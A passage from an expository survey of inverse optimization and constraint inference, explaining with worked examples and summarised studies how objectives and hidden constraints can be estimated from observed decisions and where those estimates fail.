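The error bound follows from the triangle inequality. The true decision z₀ is also on the boundary, so z is at least as close to the average as z₀ is. The distance from z to z₀ is therefore at most twice the distance from the average to z₀. If the errors are independent and average to zero, and σ² is the expected squared length of one error, the expected distance from z to z₀ is at most 2σ/√K. If σ is half an hour for the student's diary, the expected error in the schedule after a hundred entries is at most six minutes, whatever the shape of the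 feasible set.

This makes the estimated decision stable, but the estimated objective is not yet stable. If the average record is (0.90, 0.91), z is (0.90, 1), which lies on the top side, and its cone contains only multiples of (0, 1). Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a step that moves z to the corner formed by the nearest constraints. They keep that corner and report its full cone unless it fits the records much worse.

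Before the check on fit, the probability of picking the wrong corner is at most 16σ²/(Kr²), where r is the distance from the true corner to the nearest inactive constraint. At (6, 4), that constraint is x2 ≥ 0, so r = 4, and ten diary entries (K = 10) with σ = 0.5 give a bound of 2.5%. If the employer's limit were 9.5 hours, the student's corner would be (9.5, 0.5) and r would be 0.5, so a 2.5% bound would require 640 entries.

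### How the pooled estimator performed

The table gives the median time in seconds to solve random linear problems with 20 variables and 60 constraints. The absolute loss adds up the absolute differences between the records and the fitted decisions.

| Method | 10 records | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled decision, squared loss | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| One pooled decision, absolute loss | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
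| Separate decisions, standard mixed-integer method | 1.1 | over 600 | over 600 | not run |
| Separate decisions, checking each constraint in turn | 1.1 | 11.9 | 138 | 1,552 |
| Smallest total suboptimality, no fitted decision | 0.02 | 0.23 | 3.4 | 194 |

The advantage is much smaller for curved objectives. With 50 variables and a quadratic objective, the pooled method under squared loss also reached the ten-minute limit at every sample size.

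Pooling was also more accurate. In linear problems with ten variables, the median error in the decision, summed over the variables, fell from 1.5 with 10 records to 0.06 with 10,000. When the researchers fitted separate decisions and averaged them, the error stayed between 3.6 and 3.8. The unit square shows why. Suppose the true decision is (1, 1) and the records are (0.9, 1) and (1.1, 1). Fitting each record separately gives the nearest points on the top side, (0.9, 1) and (1, 1), which average (0.95, 1), while the records themselves average (1, 1).

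Predictions from the estimated objective alone were far worse, with median errors of 66 to 81 for the exact methods. The estimate made a whole side optimal, so the solver could return any corner of that side.

With the extra step and squared loss, the pooled method found the exact corner in 75% of the ten-variable problems with 10 records and in all of them with 1,000. It never found the exact corner in problems with 500 or more variables, even with 1,000 records. The method also did poorly with very noisy data. One test used four to seven records, a box with sides of 20, and a standard error of 5 per variable. Under absolute loss, the method found the right corner in 11–15% of cases and accepted a wrong one in 40–46%. When the true decision is uniquely optimal, a wrong corner's cone excludes the true objective.

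### Preparing for the worst case

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, keep all the records but allow that the records may be unrepresentative. They choose the objective with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions of situations and decisions near the observed one. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the least average distance the observed points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

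We can apply this to the unit square with the suboptimality loss. Suppose the values in θ must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the worst case can move the record (0.90, 0.91) by an average distance of 0.1. The worst-case loss is

0.10θ1 + 0.09θ2 + 0.1√(θ1² + θ2²).

The last term favours equal values, and the minimum is at about (0.46, 0.54). With the record (0.91, 0.90), the minimum is at (0.54, 0.46), so the estimate hardly changes. But if the analyst requires θ to have length 1 instead, the last term is constant and the estimate jumps between (0, 1) and (1, 0) as before. The stability comes from combining the penalty with a particular normalization, and a near-equal estimate is not evidence that the person values the two quantities almost equally.

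If the set of nearby distributions contains the true one with 95% probability, the method guarantees, with at least that probability, that the expected loss on new decisions is no higher than the calculated worst case. The set has to be large enough to cover both measurement error, which more data doesn't reduce, and sampling error, which can shrink very slowly. If the situation and the decision together consist of ten numbers, the theorem's allowance for sampling error halves only when the sample grows about a thousandfold.

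### Bounds on misfit

Bertsimas and colleagues prove a generalization bound for their variational-inequality loss. It limits the gap between the misfit on the records and the expected misfit on new data, and the limit shrinks as 1/√N, so four times as many records halve it. The bound doesn't cover the error in θ, and a worse estimate of θ can have a lower misfit. For the freelancer whose true θ is 1, the average squared violation of optimality is 0.25 at the true value but only 0.20 at the biased estimate of 0.8. New records of the same quality would give the same averages, so the biased estimate would still fit better than the true value.

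Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define a loss that measures the error in the estimated objective, but calculating it requires knowing the person's true objective.

For noiseless decisions, the bound of order d/N on wrong predictions comes from Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*. Suppose an analyst uses a convex criterion to select a single compatible objective. With probability at least 1 − β, the chance that this objective fails to make the person's next decision optimal is at most

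2(d + ln(1/β))/N,

With ten values in θ (d = 10), 1,000 records and β = 0.05, this is 2.6%. They also show that the rate is tight, so choosing differently from the compatible set can't improve it in general.

Ties weaken this guarantee. In the square, θ = (0, 1) counts as correct for any point the person chooses on the top side, even though it doesn't predict which point. Fatemi and colleagues therefore use the incenter, which lies away from the objectives that produce ties, and prove a bound of the same order for predicting the decision itself.

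### Attaching probabilities to objectives

An analyst can also report the uncertainty as a posterior distribution over the possible objectives. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi sample from such a distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Under decision-space noise, each step of the sampler makes a small random change to θ and calculates how probable the records would be under the new value, which requires solving the forward problem again for every observed situation. With a uniform prior and symmetric proposals, the sampler always accepts a change that makes the records more probable. If a change makes them half as probable, the sampler accepts it with probability one half.

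Under objective-space noise, the algorithm recovers an objective from each decision before the walk starts. Each step then only checks how probable those objectives are as random variations around the new θ, which saves a lot of time. In one setting with 20 variables, linear constraints and 1,000 records, a run took 11 minutes, compared with almost 23 hours for the decision-space algorithm.

Their 95% credible regions, the sets of objectives that hold 95% of the posterior probability, had coverage of 93–99%. With 100 simulated data sets per setting, a method with exactly 95% coverage would show about this much variation. However, the simulated noise had the form that the algorithms assumed, so the test doesn't show how well they work when that assumption is wrong. The answer can also be imprecise even when coverage is good. With linear constraints, 50 records and the higher level of decision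 noise, coverage was 94% but the typical angular spread was 54°.

When the data don't identify θ, the posterior is flat, so the credible region stays wide. If the working student keeps a diary of identical weekdays with small errors, and the prior is uniform over directions, a 95% credible region must span about 43° of the 45° cone at (6, 4), whether the diary covers a hundred days or ten thousand.

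The posterior still assigns exact-looking probabilities within the cone. It gives a 59% chance that an hour of study is worth less than half an hour of work to this student, because those objectives take up 26.6 of the 45 degrees. If the prior were uniform over the ratio θ2/θ1 between 0 and 1, the probability would be 50%. The difference comes entirely from the prior, so we can't use the diary to choose between the two figures.

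The algorithm for objective-space noise can produce an overconfident posterior here. Suppose an accurate diary shows (6, 4) every day, and the analyst's selection rule picks (1, 0) each time. The posterior then concentrates around (1, 0) as the days accumulate, even though each day's data are compatible with every vector in the cone. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi note that the choice of representative matters less as varied situations add information, but identical weekdays don't add any information.

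## Can hidden constraints be recovered when the objective is known?

Sometimes an observer knows what a person wants but not what limits them. For example, a delivery driver on a fixed fee wants the shortest route, but an outsider may not know which roads are closed to the van. If the feasible set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed, the observer can enclose it between an inner and an outer bound.

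### Two bounds on the feasible set

Suppose the observer sees several decisions from the same feasible set, each the best under a known objective. The k-th decision is xᵏ and its objective is θᵏ, where k is a label, not a power.

The person carried out every decision xᵏ, so each one is allowed. Because the set of allowed decisions is convex, it also contains all mixtures of them. These mixtures form the convex hull of the observed decisions, which is the inner bound on the allowed set.

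The outer bound comes from what the person did not choose. If an allowed decision y had been better than xᵏ under θᵏ, the person would have chosen it, so every allowed y must satisfy (θᵏ)ᵀy ≤ (θᵏ)ᵀxᵏ for all k.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove both bounds for a single known objective, and the same argument works for several. The observed decisions can't narrow down the constraints any further, because any convex set between the two bounds contains all of those decisions and nothing better than them, and so explains the data perfectly.

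The inner bound holds even if the person chooses badly, as long as the feasible set is convex and the records are accurate. The outer bound doesn't require convexity, but it assumes the person optimizes. If they sometimes settle for a decision worth up to ε less than the best, the outer bound loosens to (θᵏ)ᵀy ≤ (θᵏ)ᵀxᵏ + ε.

### The student's hidden limits

Suppose we know how much the working student values each activity, but we don't know about the ten-hour day or the employer's six-hour limit. We also know that hours can't be negative and that doing nothing, (0, 0), is allowed. In an ordinary week the student has θ = (1, ½) and chooses (6, 4). Before exams they have θ = (½, 1) and choose (0, 10).

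The inner bound is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 10), which has an area of 30. The first choice is worth 8 and the second is worth 10, so the outer bound is

x1 + ½x2 ≤ 8 and ½x1 + x2 ≤ 10, with x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0.

Its corners are (0, 0), (8, 0), (4, 8) and (0, 10), and its area is 52. The true feasible set has an area of 42.

| Schedule (work, study) | Inside inner bound | Inside outer bound | Actually allowed |
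|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (5, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (4, 8) | No | Yes | No |
| (8, 2) | No | No | No |

We know that (3, 6) is allowed and (8, 2) isn't, but we can't tell from the two choices whether the student could work five hours and study for one, or fit twelve hours of activity into a day.

The bounds also limit what we can predict. If the student came to value both activities equally, with θ = (1, 1), their best schedule would be worth between 10, the maximum over the inner bound, and 12, the maximum over the outer bound.

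### Closing the gap

Suppose we then observe the student with θ = (1, 1), and they choose (6, 4) again. This choice under the new objective implies that x1 + x2 can't exceed 10. The area of the outer bound falls from 52 to 46, while the inner bound stays the same.

If we could observe decisions under objectives in every direction, the inner and outer bounds would meet. The outer bound would shrink to the allowed set, because a closed convex set is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, and each objective gives us the tightest half-space in its direction. The inner bound would grow to cover the same set. If it missed some allowed region, a decision in that region would score better under some objective than every observed decision, and we would have seen the person choose such a decision under that objective.

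A finite number of decisions can exactly determine a feasible set with flat sides, but not a linear objective. In the student's case, the objectives (1, 1) and (1, 0) are perpendicular to the two unknown sides, so the decisions made under them reduce the outer bound to the true set. To rule out a smaller set, we would also have to see the student choose every corner.

However, people's objectives rarely point in every direction. If the student values both activities, they will choose (6, 4) or (0, 10) unless there is a tie. More objectives of this kind can lower the outer bound towards 42, but the inner bound stays at 30. The difference is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (6, 4), which contains the schedules with little study.

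Suppose a scholarship requires at least one hour of study for every three hours of work. This forbids (6, 0) and (5, 1), but the student already studies more than the rule requires. The rule's multiplier is therefore zero under every objective we observe, and removing it wouldn't change any of their choices. It would matter only if the student began to dislike studying. With θ = (1, −0.1), they would choose (6, 2) under the rule and (6, 0) without it.

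Background knowledge can sometimes show that a choice is allowed when further observations can't. If we know that the student is always free to do less of either activity, then (6, 0) must be allowed because (6, 4) is. Adding this point raises the area of the inner bound from 30 to 42.

### Moving the nearest constraint

Chan and Kaw (2018) choose among the feasible sets that fit by changing a prior estimate of the constraints as little as possible (*Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*). They take the limits b as known and estimate the rates in A from a single decision. They don't fix the objective in advance, so the decision only has to be optimal under some nonzero θ.

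For that, the decision has to lie on the boundary of the feasible set. If it lies inside the estimated set, the analyst can adjust one constraint until it passes through the decision. When we measure changes by straight-line distance, the smallest adjustment to constraint i is

new aᵢ = aᵢ + ((bᵢ − aᵢᵀx) / ‖x‖²) x.

If all constraints have equal weight, the constraint with the least slack needs the smallest change. A decision outside the estimated set requires more adjustment, because the analyst also has to move every constraint it violates.

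Suppose we start with the ten-hour day and the six-hour work limit, but the student chooses three hours of work and six of study. The schedule leaves one hour of the day unused and is three hours short of the work limit, so we adjust the time constraint, which needs the smaller change. Since ‖x‖² = 9 + 36 = 45, the new rates are 1 + 3/45 for work and 1 + 6/45 for study. Each hour of work now takes up an extra four minutes of the day, and each hour of study an extra eight. The student might need that time for travel and breaks, but the split between four minutes and eight comes from minimizing the adjustment.

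The method also returns an objective of about (1.07, 1.13), the normal of the moved constraint. If we already know that θ = (1, ½), this solution fails because the student could replace some study with work, still fill the day, and be better off.

Chan and Kaw also cover cases where the analyst restricts the possible rates, for instance to certain ranges. It may then be impossible to make any constraint reach the decision. In that case, their method finds the rates that minimize the gap between the decision and its nearest constraint.

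### Using the objective as a constraint

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh fix the objective. They start with several decisions known to be allowed and call the best of these under θ the preferred decision, x*. They then look for constraints that allow all of these decisions and make x* optimal.

This problem is hard because it involves products of unknown multipliers and unknown constraints. Adding one more constraint, the outer bound θᵀx ≤ θᵀx*, avoids these products. Every compatible feasible set already satisfies the outer bound, so adding it excludes none of them. If its multiplier is 1 and all the others are zero, x* meets the optimality conditions whatever the other constraints are. The other constraints then only have to allow the observed decisions, so aᵢᵀxᵏ ≤ bᵢ for every k, which is linear in the unknown aᵢ and bᵢ. In an example with 19 decisions, a standard solver couldn't find the best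 solution to most versions of the original problem, but all of them could be solved in the new form.

The added constraint usually isn't a rule that anyone imposed. If we see only (6, 4) under θ = (1, ½), the constraint is that work plus half of study can't exceed eight hours. If we took this literally, we would predict that the student will study sixteen hours a day before exams.

The analyst also has to choose among the remaining constraint sets, either by staying close to a prior guess or by using one of several ways to place the constraints near the observed decisions. In a small example, the known objective is to maximize x1 + x2, and the five observed decisions are (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). The solver returned two different sets that both fit these data exactly, depending on the preference it was given. With no preference, it returned an infinite strip between two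 parallel lines. With a preference for constraints that were equally close to all the decisions and then as close as possible overall, it returned the unit square around the five points.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh also applied the method to 100 daily records of food intake covering 26 foods. They tested two assumed objectives, eating as much protein as possible and eating as little sodium as possible. With only eight nutritional limits, the best high-protein diet included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage. Adding 30 inferred constraints cut its average distance from the recorded diets from 30.5 to 15.2, and the distance for the low-sodium diet fell from 19.0 to 14.5. Much of this improvement was expected because the inferred constraints were chosen to enclose the recorded diets. It doesn't show whether the dieter would have refused the juice and sausage.

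### Learning from rejected decisions

A failed attempt can reveal a limit that successful decisions don't. Suppose the student tries to fit in three hours of work and eight of study, and can't. The outer bound allowed (3, 8), so the failure is new information. It also rules out (4, 8). We know from the inner bound that (2, 8) is allowed. Since (3, 8) is halfway between (2, 8) and (4, 8), it would be allowed if (4, 8) were. The failure reduces the area that might be allowed from 52 to 51.1.

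*Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) extends the earlier method to use decisions that an expert has rejected. Each rejected decision must violate at least one constraint, and yes-or-no variables record which. The method also covers curved objectives and constraints, as long as the feasible set is convex. For a curved objective, the supporting constraint uses the gradient at the preferred decision in place of θ. No rejected decision may be a weighted average of accepted ones, because any convex set that contains the accepted decisions would also contain the rejected one.

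If the analyst can add as many constraints as needed, a solution always exists with at most one constraint per rejected decision, plus one to make the preferred decision optimal. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the inferred constraints are the expert's own.

The researchers tested the method on radiotherapy plans for breast cancer, where an oncologist accepts or rejects each plan. None of the accepted plans met all eight clinical guidelines, so the oncologists were evidently using other criteria. The researchers inferred ten constraints from 60% of the plans and tested them on the rest. On average, 94% of the accepted test plans satisfied the inferred constraints, and 98% of the plans that satisfied them had been accepted. But only five of the 105 plans came from real patients, and only one of those five had been rejected. The researchers made the other 100 by randomly changing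 the doses in the real plans by up to 20% and keeping the original verdicts. The test plans were therefore usually variations on plans used to infer the constraints, so the high scores are weak evidence of how the method would perform on new patients.

### Paths not taken

Convexity is a poor assumption for movement. Someone can walk round a pond in a park on either side, but the average of the two paths goes through the water. Without this assumption, the inner bound shrinks to the places where the person went.

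The reasoning behind the outer bound still works. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the observer knows the objective the person is minimizing, such as path length. Any path that has a lower value on that objective and obeys the known constraints must break a hidden one, or the person would have taken it. This shows that some part of the path is forbidden, but not which part.

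One method divides the space into cells and treats each cell as either allowed or forbidden. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be allowed, and every path that is better under the known objective must contain at least one forbidden cell. If a better path differs from the demonstrated one in only a single cell, that cell must be forbidden. To find which cells are certainly forbidden, the method marks each one as allowed in turn and checks whether any map still meets these conditions. If none does, the cell must be forbidden.

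In one experiment, a 5 × 5 grid contained a hidden U-shaped forbidden region. A traveller who could move diagonally took the shortest allowed path between a start and a goal. Before any demonstration there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. The table gives the number that still fitted after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Using only the cells visited | Also using cheaper paths not taken |
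|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations covered 17 cells and left eight unvisited. Paths that scored better than the demonstrations under the known objective showed that six of the eight were forbidden, and that at least one of the other two was. No further demonstration could settle which, because every better-scoring path through one of the two cells also passes through the other.

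Chou and colleagues prove that an observer can be certain only about places within one step of the edge of a forbidden region, where a step is the farthest the person can move between two recorded positions. The larger the region, the more of it remains uncertain. To conclude that one particular place is forbidden, the observer has to know that every other position on the path that would have met the objective better is allowed, including those just before and after it. If someone always walks round a pond, we can't tell from their route whether they would be allowed to stand on an island in the middle.

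### The smallest set of constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of decisions. The observer knows the reward function and looks for the forbidden states or actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints could otherwise explain the same behaviour. Even with a known reward, many sets of constraints fit, including one that forbids everything the person never did.

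The usual remedy is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with no constraints and repeatedly add the one that makes the observed behaviour most probable. They assume that a person usually, but not always, takes the best path, with the probability of each allowed path proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward.

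Suppose someone can walk to work through a park, along a road or beside a river, with total rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and they always take the road. If all three routes are open, the model gives the road a probability of 24% on each trip. Closing the river path raises this only to 27%, but closing the park raises it to 73%. The method therefore closes the park first, which would explain why the person passes up the best route.

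Closing the river path too would raise the probability of the road to 100%. Maximising likelihood alone would therefore mean forbidding everything the person doesn't do, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. In Liu and colleagues' version, the analyst scores a set of constraints by taking the logarithm of the total probability that the forbidden paths had in the unconstrained model, then subtracting a penalty α for each constraint. In that model, the park had a probability of 67% and the river path 9%. If α is above about 0.13, the best solution closes only the park, and if α is lower, it closes both. The walker's behaviour is the same in either case, so whether the river path is judged to be closed depends on the analyst's choice of α.

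Listing forbidden items one by one is impractical when states and actions vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Malik and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the probability that an action is allowed in a given state. The algorithm repeatedly finds a good policy under the current constraints, compares it with the person's behaviour, and tightens the constraints where the policy goes and the person doesn't. It replaces the penalty on the number of constraints with a penalty on forbidding too much.

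The smallest-set rule treats whatever the person avoids as allowed unless avoiding it leaves them much worse off. For the student, the fewest restrictions would correspond to the outer bound, which allows a twelve-hour day of four hours' work and eight hours' study. The rule is a risky default for learning what is unsafe, because it can easily miss a real prohibition that leaves the person only slightly worse off.

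The probability model can also produce the opposite mistake. If the park is closed and the river path is open, the model gives someone only about a 4% chance of taking the road ten times in a row, so the ten trips look like evidence that the river path is closed too. But someone who always takes the best available route would never take the river path, even if it were open.

Both conclusions also depend on the right reward function. If the walker avoids the park out of fear of dogs, and the assumed rewards leave this out, the method will incorrectly treat the park as closed.

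## Can goals and constraints be told apart when both are unknown?

If we know neither a person's goal nor their constraints, one decision tells us nothing about the goal. Take any observed decision x̂ and any nonzero objective θ, and suppose the person faces the constraint

θᵀx ≤ θᵀx̂.

The decision x̂ meets this constraint with equality, and no other point that satisfies it scores higher under θ, so x̂ is optimal with a multiplier of 1. This holds for any θ, so every objective fits the decision. Even a student with θ = (−1, −1), who hates both work and study, could choose (6, 4) if a rule required at least ten hours of the two combined.

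More decisions don't help if the constraints can change freely between situations, because we can invent a constraint of this kind for each one.

We can learn something about the goal if we know some of the options the person turned down. If y was allowed and the person chose x̂, then θᵀx̂ ≥ θᵀy, whatever the other constraints were. Suppose we know neither the length of the student's day nor the employer's limit, but we do know that (0, 10) and (6, 0) were allowed. Choosing (6, 4) over (0, 10) implies θ1 ≥ θ2, and choosing it over (6, 0) implies θ2 ≥ 0. This is the same 45-degree cone we found earlier using all the constraints. Learning about the goal therefore requires knowing enough of the allowed options, but not which options were forbidden.

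### Why a limit and a penalty look alike

Suppose Ana chooses her speed v to maximize 120v − ½v² and obeys a limit of 100 km/h. The number 120 represents her haste, since it is the speed she would choose without the limit. At 100 the slope of her objective is 120 − 100 = 20, so the multiplier on the limit is 20.

Ben is in the same hurry and ignores the limit, but his dislike of speed subtracts 20 from his objective for each km/h. He maximizes 120v − ½v² − 20v, so his best speed is also 100 km/h.

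More generally, suppose a person maximizes f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where f is concave and g is convex. If the chosen decision has a multiplier λ that satisfies the optimality conditions, it also maximizes f(x) − λg(x) with that constraint removed. The penalty term λg(x) therefore explains the decision as well as the constraint does.

We can also turn a penalty into a limit, and this direction doesn't need any assumption about curvature. Suppose x̂ maximizes f(x) − λg(x) with λ ≥ 0. For any y with g(y) ≤ g(x̂),

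f(y) ≤ f(x̂) − λ(g(x̂) − g(y)) ≤ f(x̂).

So x̂ is also the best decision for someone who has no dislike of g but must keep it at or below g(x̂).

With a linear objective, replacing a limit with a penalty makes other choices tie with the observed one. For the student with θ = (3, 2), the employer's limit has a multiplier of 1. Replacing the limit with a penalty of 1 per hour of work gives θ = (2, 2). The schedule (6, 4) is still optimal, but it ties with every other schedule that fills the day and has no negative hours.

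### Which changes separate them

A third driver, Carl, is in as much of a hurry as Ana and Ben. He does not dislike speed, but he pays a fine of 50 for each km/h above the limit.

| Situation | Ana (obeys the limit) | Ben (dislikes speed) | Carl (pays fines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste 120, limit 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Haste 130, limit 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Haste 120, limit 110 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
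| Haste 130, limit 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Haste 160, limit 100 | 100 | 140 | 110 |

Only Ben speeds up when both drivers are in more of a hurry, and only Ana speeds up when the limit rises. If haste and the limit both rise by 10, Ana and Ben drive at the same speed again. So we need a change that affects only the goal or only the constraints, and we have to know which it affected. An observer who sees only that a driver's speed rose from 100 to 110 can't tell whether this is Ben in more of a hurry or Ana with a new limit.

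The change also has to be large enough. At a limit of 100, Carl behaves exactly like Ana until his haste exceeds 150. If we have only seen a driver keep to 100 at a haste of 130, we know that any penalty for going faster is at least 30 per km/h, but not whether enough haste would make them exceed 100.

A penalty is even harder to tell from a limit that applies only on average. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) study such limits in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, such as using no more than three units of energy per trip on average. Suppose Ana only has to keep her average speed at 100, and her haste is 130 on half her trips and 110 on the other half. She does best by applying the same multiplier, 20, to every trip, so she drives at 110 and 90. Ben would drive at the same speeds. Their speeds differ only if average haste changes. If haste rises by 10 on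 every trip, Ana's multiplier rises to 30 and her speeds stay the same, while Ben speeds up to 120 and 100. Gaurav and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known.

An inferred constraint can also reflect what the person is physically able to do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods approximate the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. This set depends on how the vehicle or body moves. Suppose that at a given speed a car needs 40 metres to stop and a lorry needs 60. A method would infer that driving at this speed is forbidden within 60 metres of a wall if it learned from lorries, but within 40 metres if it learned from cars. The paper proposes collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics and keeping only what is forbidden under all of them. In this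 example that would leave 40 metres, which is closer to the real constraint of not hitting the wall.

### Replacing constraints with corrections to the reward

Some researchers have asked whether we need to infer constraints. If a penalty explains the same behaviour, we could instead use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a correction to add to the known reward.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of constraints, constraint inference can be treated as reward inference. The usual methods run three nested searches, for a cost function, a multiplier λ on it, and the best policy given both. If the class of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of each cost, λ is redundant, because λ times a candidate is another candidate. Removing λ leaves only the searches for a cost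 function and a policy, which makes the problem a case of reward inference.

They tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had limits on their position. Their full method earned more reward before the first violation than a standard constraint-inference method, a statistically significant difference on all four summary measures. It also violated the limits less often, and that difference was significant on three of the four measures. The two methods used different underlying learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier.

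The correction also needs less data. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs. The bound for constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. If γ = 0.9, the bound is 100 times larger.

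But Yue and colleagues also show that a correction may stop protecting against unsafe behaviour when the reward or the dynamics change. In the driver example, if we watch Ana and learn a correction of −20 per km/h, our model describes Ben instead. When haste rises to 130, the model recommends 110, which breaks Ana's limit. Similarly, Liu and colleagues describe a case where banning a state and charging a penalty of slightly more than 1 for entering it lead to the same behaviour. In a new task where passing through that state gains 2, the penalty would no longer keep anyone out. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that rewards transfer to new tasks efficiently only if the model represents safety explicitly.

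Hugessen and colleagues had already argued that nothing need be lost in a new task, because we can learn the cost as a correction and then use it in the new task as a constraint with a new multiplier. For the drivers, this means keeping speed as the learned cost, capping it at 100, and letting the multiplier rise from 20 to 30. This predicts Ana's speed correctly, but it predicts 100 for Ben, who would drive at 110. The original records fit both a cap and a penalty, so whoever transfers the cost has to decide which it is.

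### Estimating both at once

Methods that estimate the goal and the constraints together have to restrict the possible answers. One restriction is to assume that we know the constraint matrix A, so that only θ and the limits b are unknown. Chan and colleagues describe how to find the θ and b closest to a prior guess (θ̂, b̂):

minimize ‖(θ, b) − (θ̂, b̂)‖ subject to
0 ≤ b − Ax̂ ≤ Mz, 0 ≤ λ ≤ M(1 − z), Aᵀλ = θ.

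Here M is a large number and each entry of z is 0 or 1. If zᵢ = 0, constraint i must be active and may have a positive multiplier. If zᵢ = 1, the constraint may be slack, but its multiplier must be zero. The analyst can also impose any further restrictions on θ and b.

This method always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we know that the student's day has ten hours, and we guess that θ = (3, 2) and that the employer allows at most eight hours of work. We then see the student choose (6, 4). Under our guess, only the ten-hour constraint is active at that point, so (6, 4) is optimal only if θ is a multiple of (1, 1). We can either change the objective, for instance to (2.5, 2.5), or lower the employer's limit to six. The sum of absolute changes is 1 for the new objective and 2 for the new limit, so the method changes the objective. If we had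 written the same guess as θ = (9, 6), the change to the objective would be 3 and the change to the limit would still be 2, so the method would change the limit. Rescaling θ has no effect on the student's behaviour, yet it determines whether we conclude that the student likes work and study equally or that the employer is stricter than we thought.

Another approach is to restrict how the goal and the limits vary between situations. Suppose we know how late Ana is for each trip, u, and she maximizes (a + u)v − ½v² subject to v ≤ b, with a and b the same on every trip. If she drives at 80 when u is −40 and at 100 when u is −10, 0 or 10, then a must be 120 and b must be 100. We learn her goal from the trip where the limit didn't bind and the limit from the trips where it did. If b could vary with u in any way, we couldn't tell the goal and the limit apart, since a different limit on each trip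 could explain any speeds.

*Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* (Tan, Terekhov and Delong, 2020) uses this approach for linear programs in which the objective, A and b can all depend on known features of the situation and a list of unknown weights. The method adjusts the weights to make the observed decisions as close to optimal as possible, while requiring every decision to be feasible under the estimated constraints. Without the feasibility requirement, an infeasible decision could seem to fit perfectly, as (1.1, 0.9) did in the unit square.

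They tested 100 random problems with ten variables, 80 constraints, six unknown weights and 20 observed decisions. Their method fitted all the training decisions in 60–75% of the problems. A standard search that doesn't use gradients did so in 25%, and random search failed. In another test, they treated all 890 coefficients of the linear program as unknown, and their method consistently achieved a perfect fit. That isn't impressive, because the negative result at the start of this section shows that a model with so much freedom can fit the decisions without being right.

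Even a model with few weights can fit perfectly and predict badly. In one example from Tan and colleagues, the model fits two training situations with no error, but its average squared error measure is 0.89 on new situations. The best decision in a linear program jumps from corner to corner as conditions change, and the two observations don't show where the jumps occur. Tan and colleagues suggest that pairs of observations on either side of a jump are the most valuable. They also estimated costs and capacities together on a small road network, where their method beat both alternatives on training and test data. They left noisy observations to future work.

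Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, look for conclusions that hold for every combination of goal and constraint that fits the demonstrations. They call a position forbidden only if every such combination forbids it, the same rule they used in earlier work where the goal was known. Uncertainty about the goal adds possible combinations, so it can only reduce what they learn.

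The size of the reduction depends on which kinds of goal we consider possible. In one example, a traveller goes around a box-shaped obstacle, and the observer tries two families of cost functions that the traveller might be minimizing.

| Family of costs | Unknown weights | Allowed weights | What the observer learns about the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared horizontal and vertical steps | 2 | −5 to 5 | Nothing |
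| Even powers of the steps, up to the 20th | 20 | 0.001 to 5 | Its exact position and size |

If weights can be negative, the traveller may want the longest possible path and might take the observed detours even without an obstacle. Positive weights mean that the traveller dislikes every step, so there must be a reason for the detour. Knowing the sign of a preference can therefore be more useful than knowing its exact form.

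These results rely only on local optimality, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it. People can find such a path more easily than the best one overall, but an observer can infer less from it about the constraints. In another of their examples, an infinitely thin barrier could explain the detours, so an observer couldn't be certain that any area was forbidden. Chou and colleagues also inferred 15 constraint parameters for a robot bartender from five human demonstrations in virtual reality, in 17.2 seconds. The parameters included the edges of the bar, how far a drink could tilt and how close the arm could come to a customer. For that test, though, they specified in advance that the demonstrators wanted to keep the arm's movements short.

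### How hard the joint problem is

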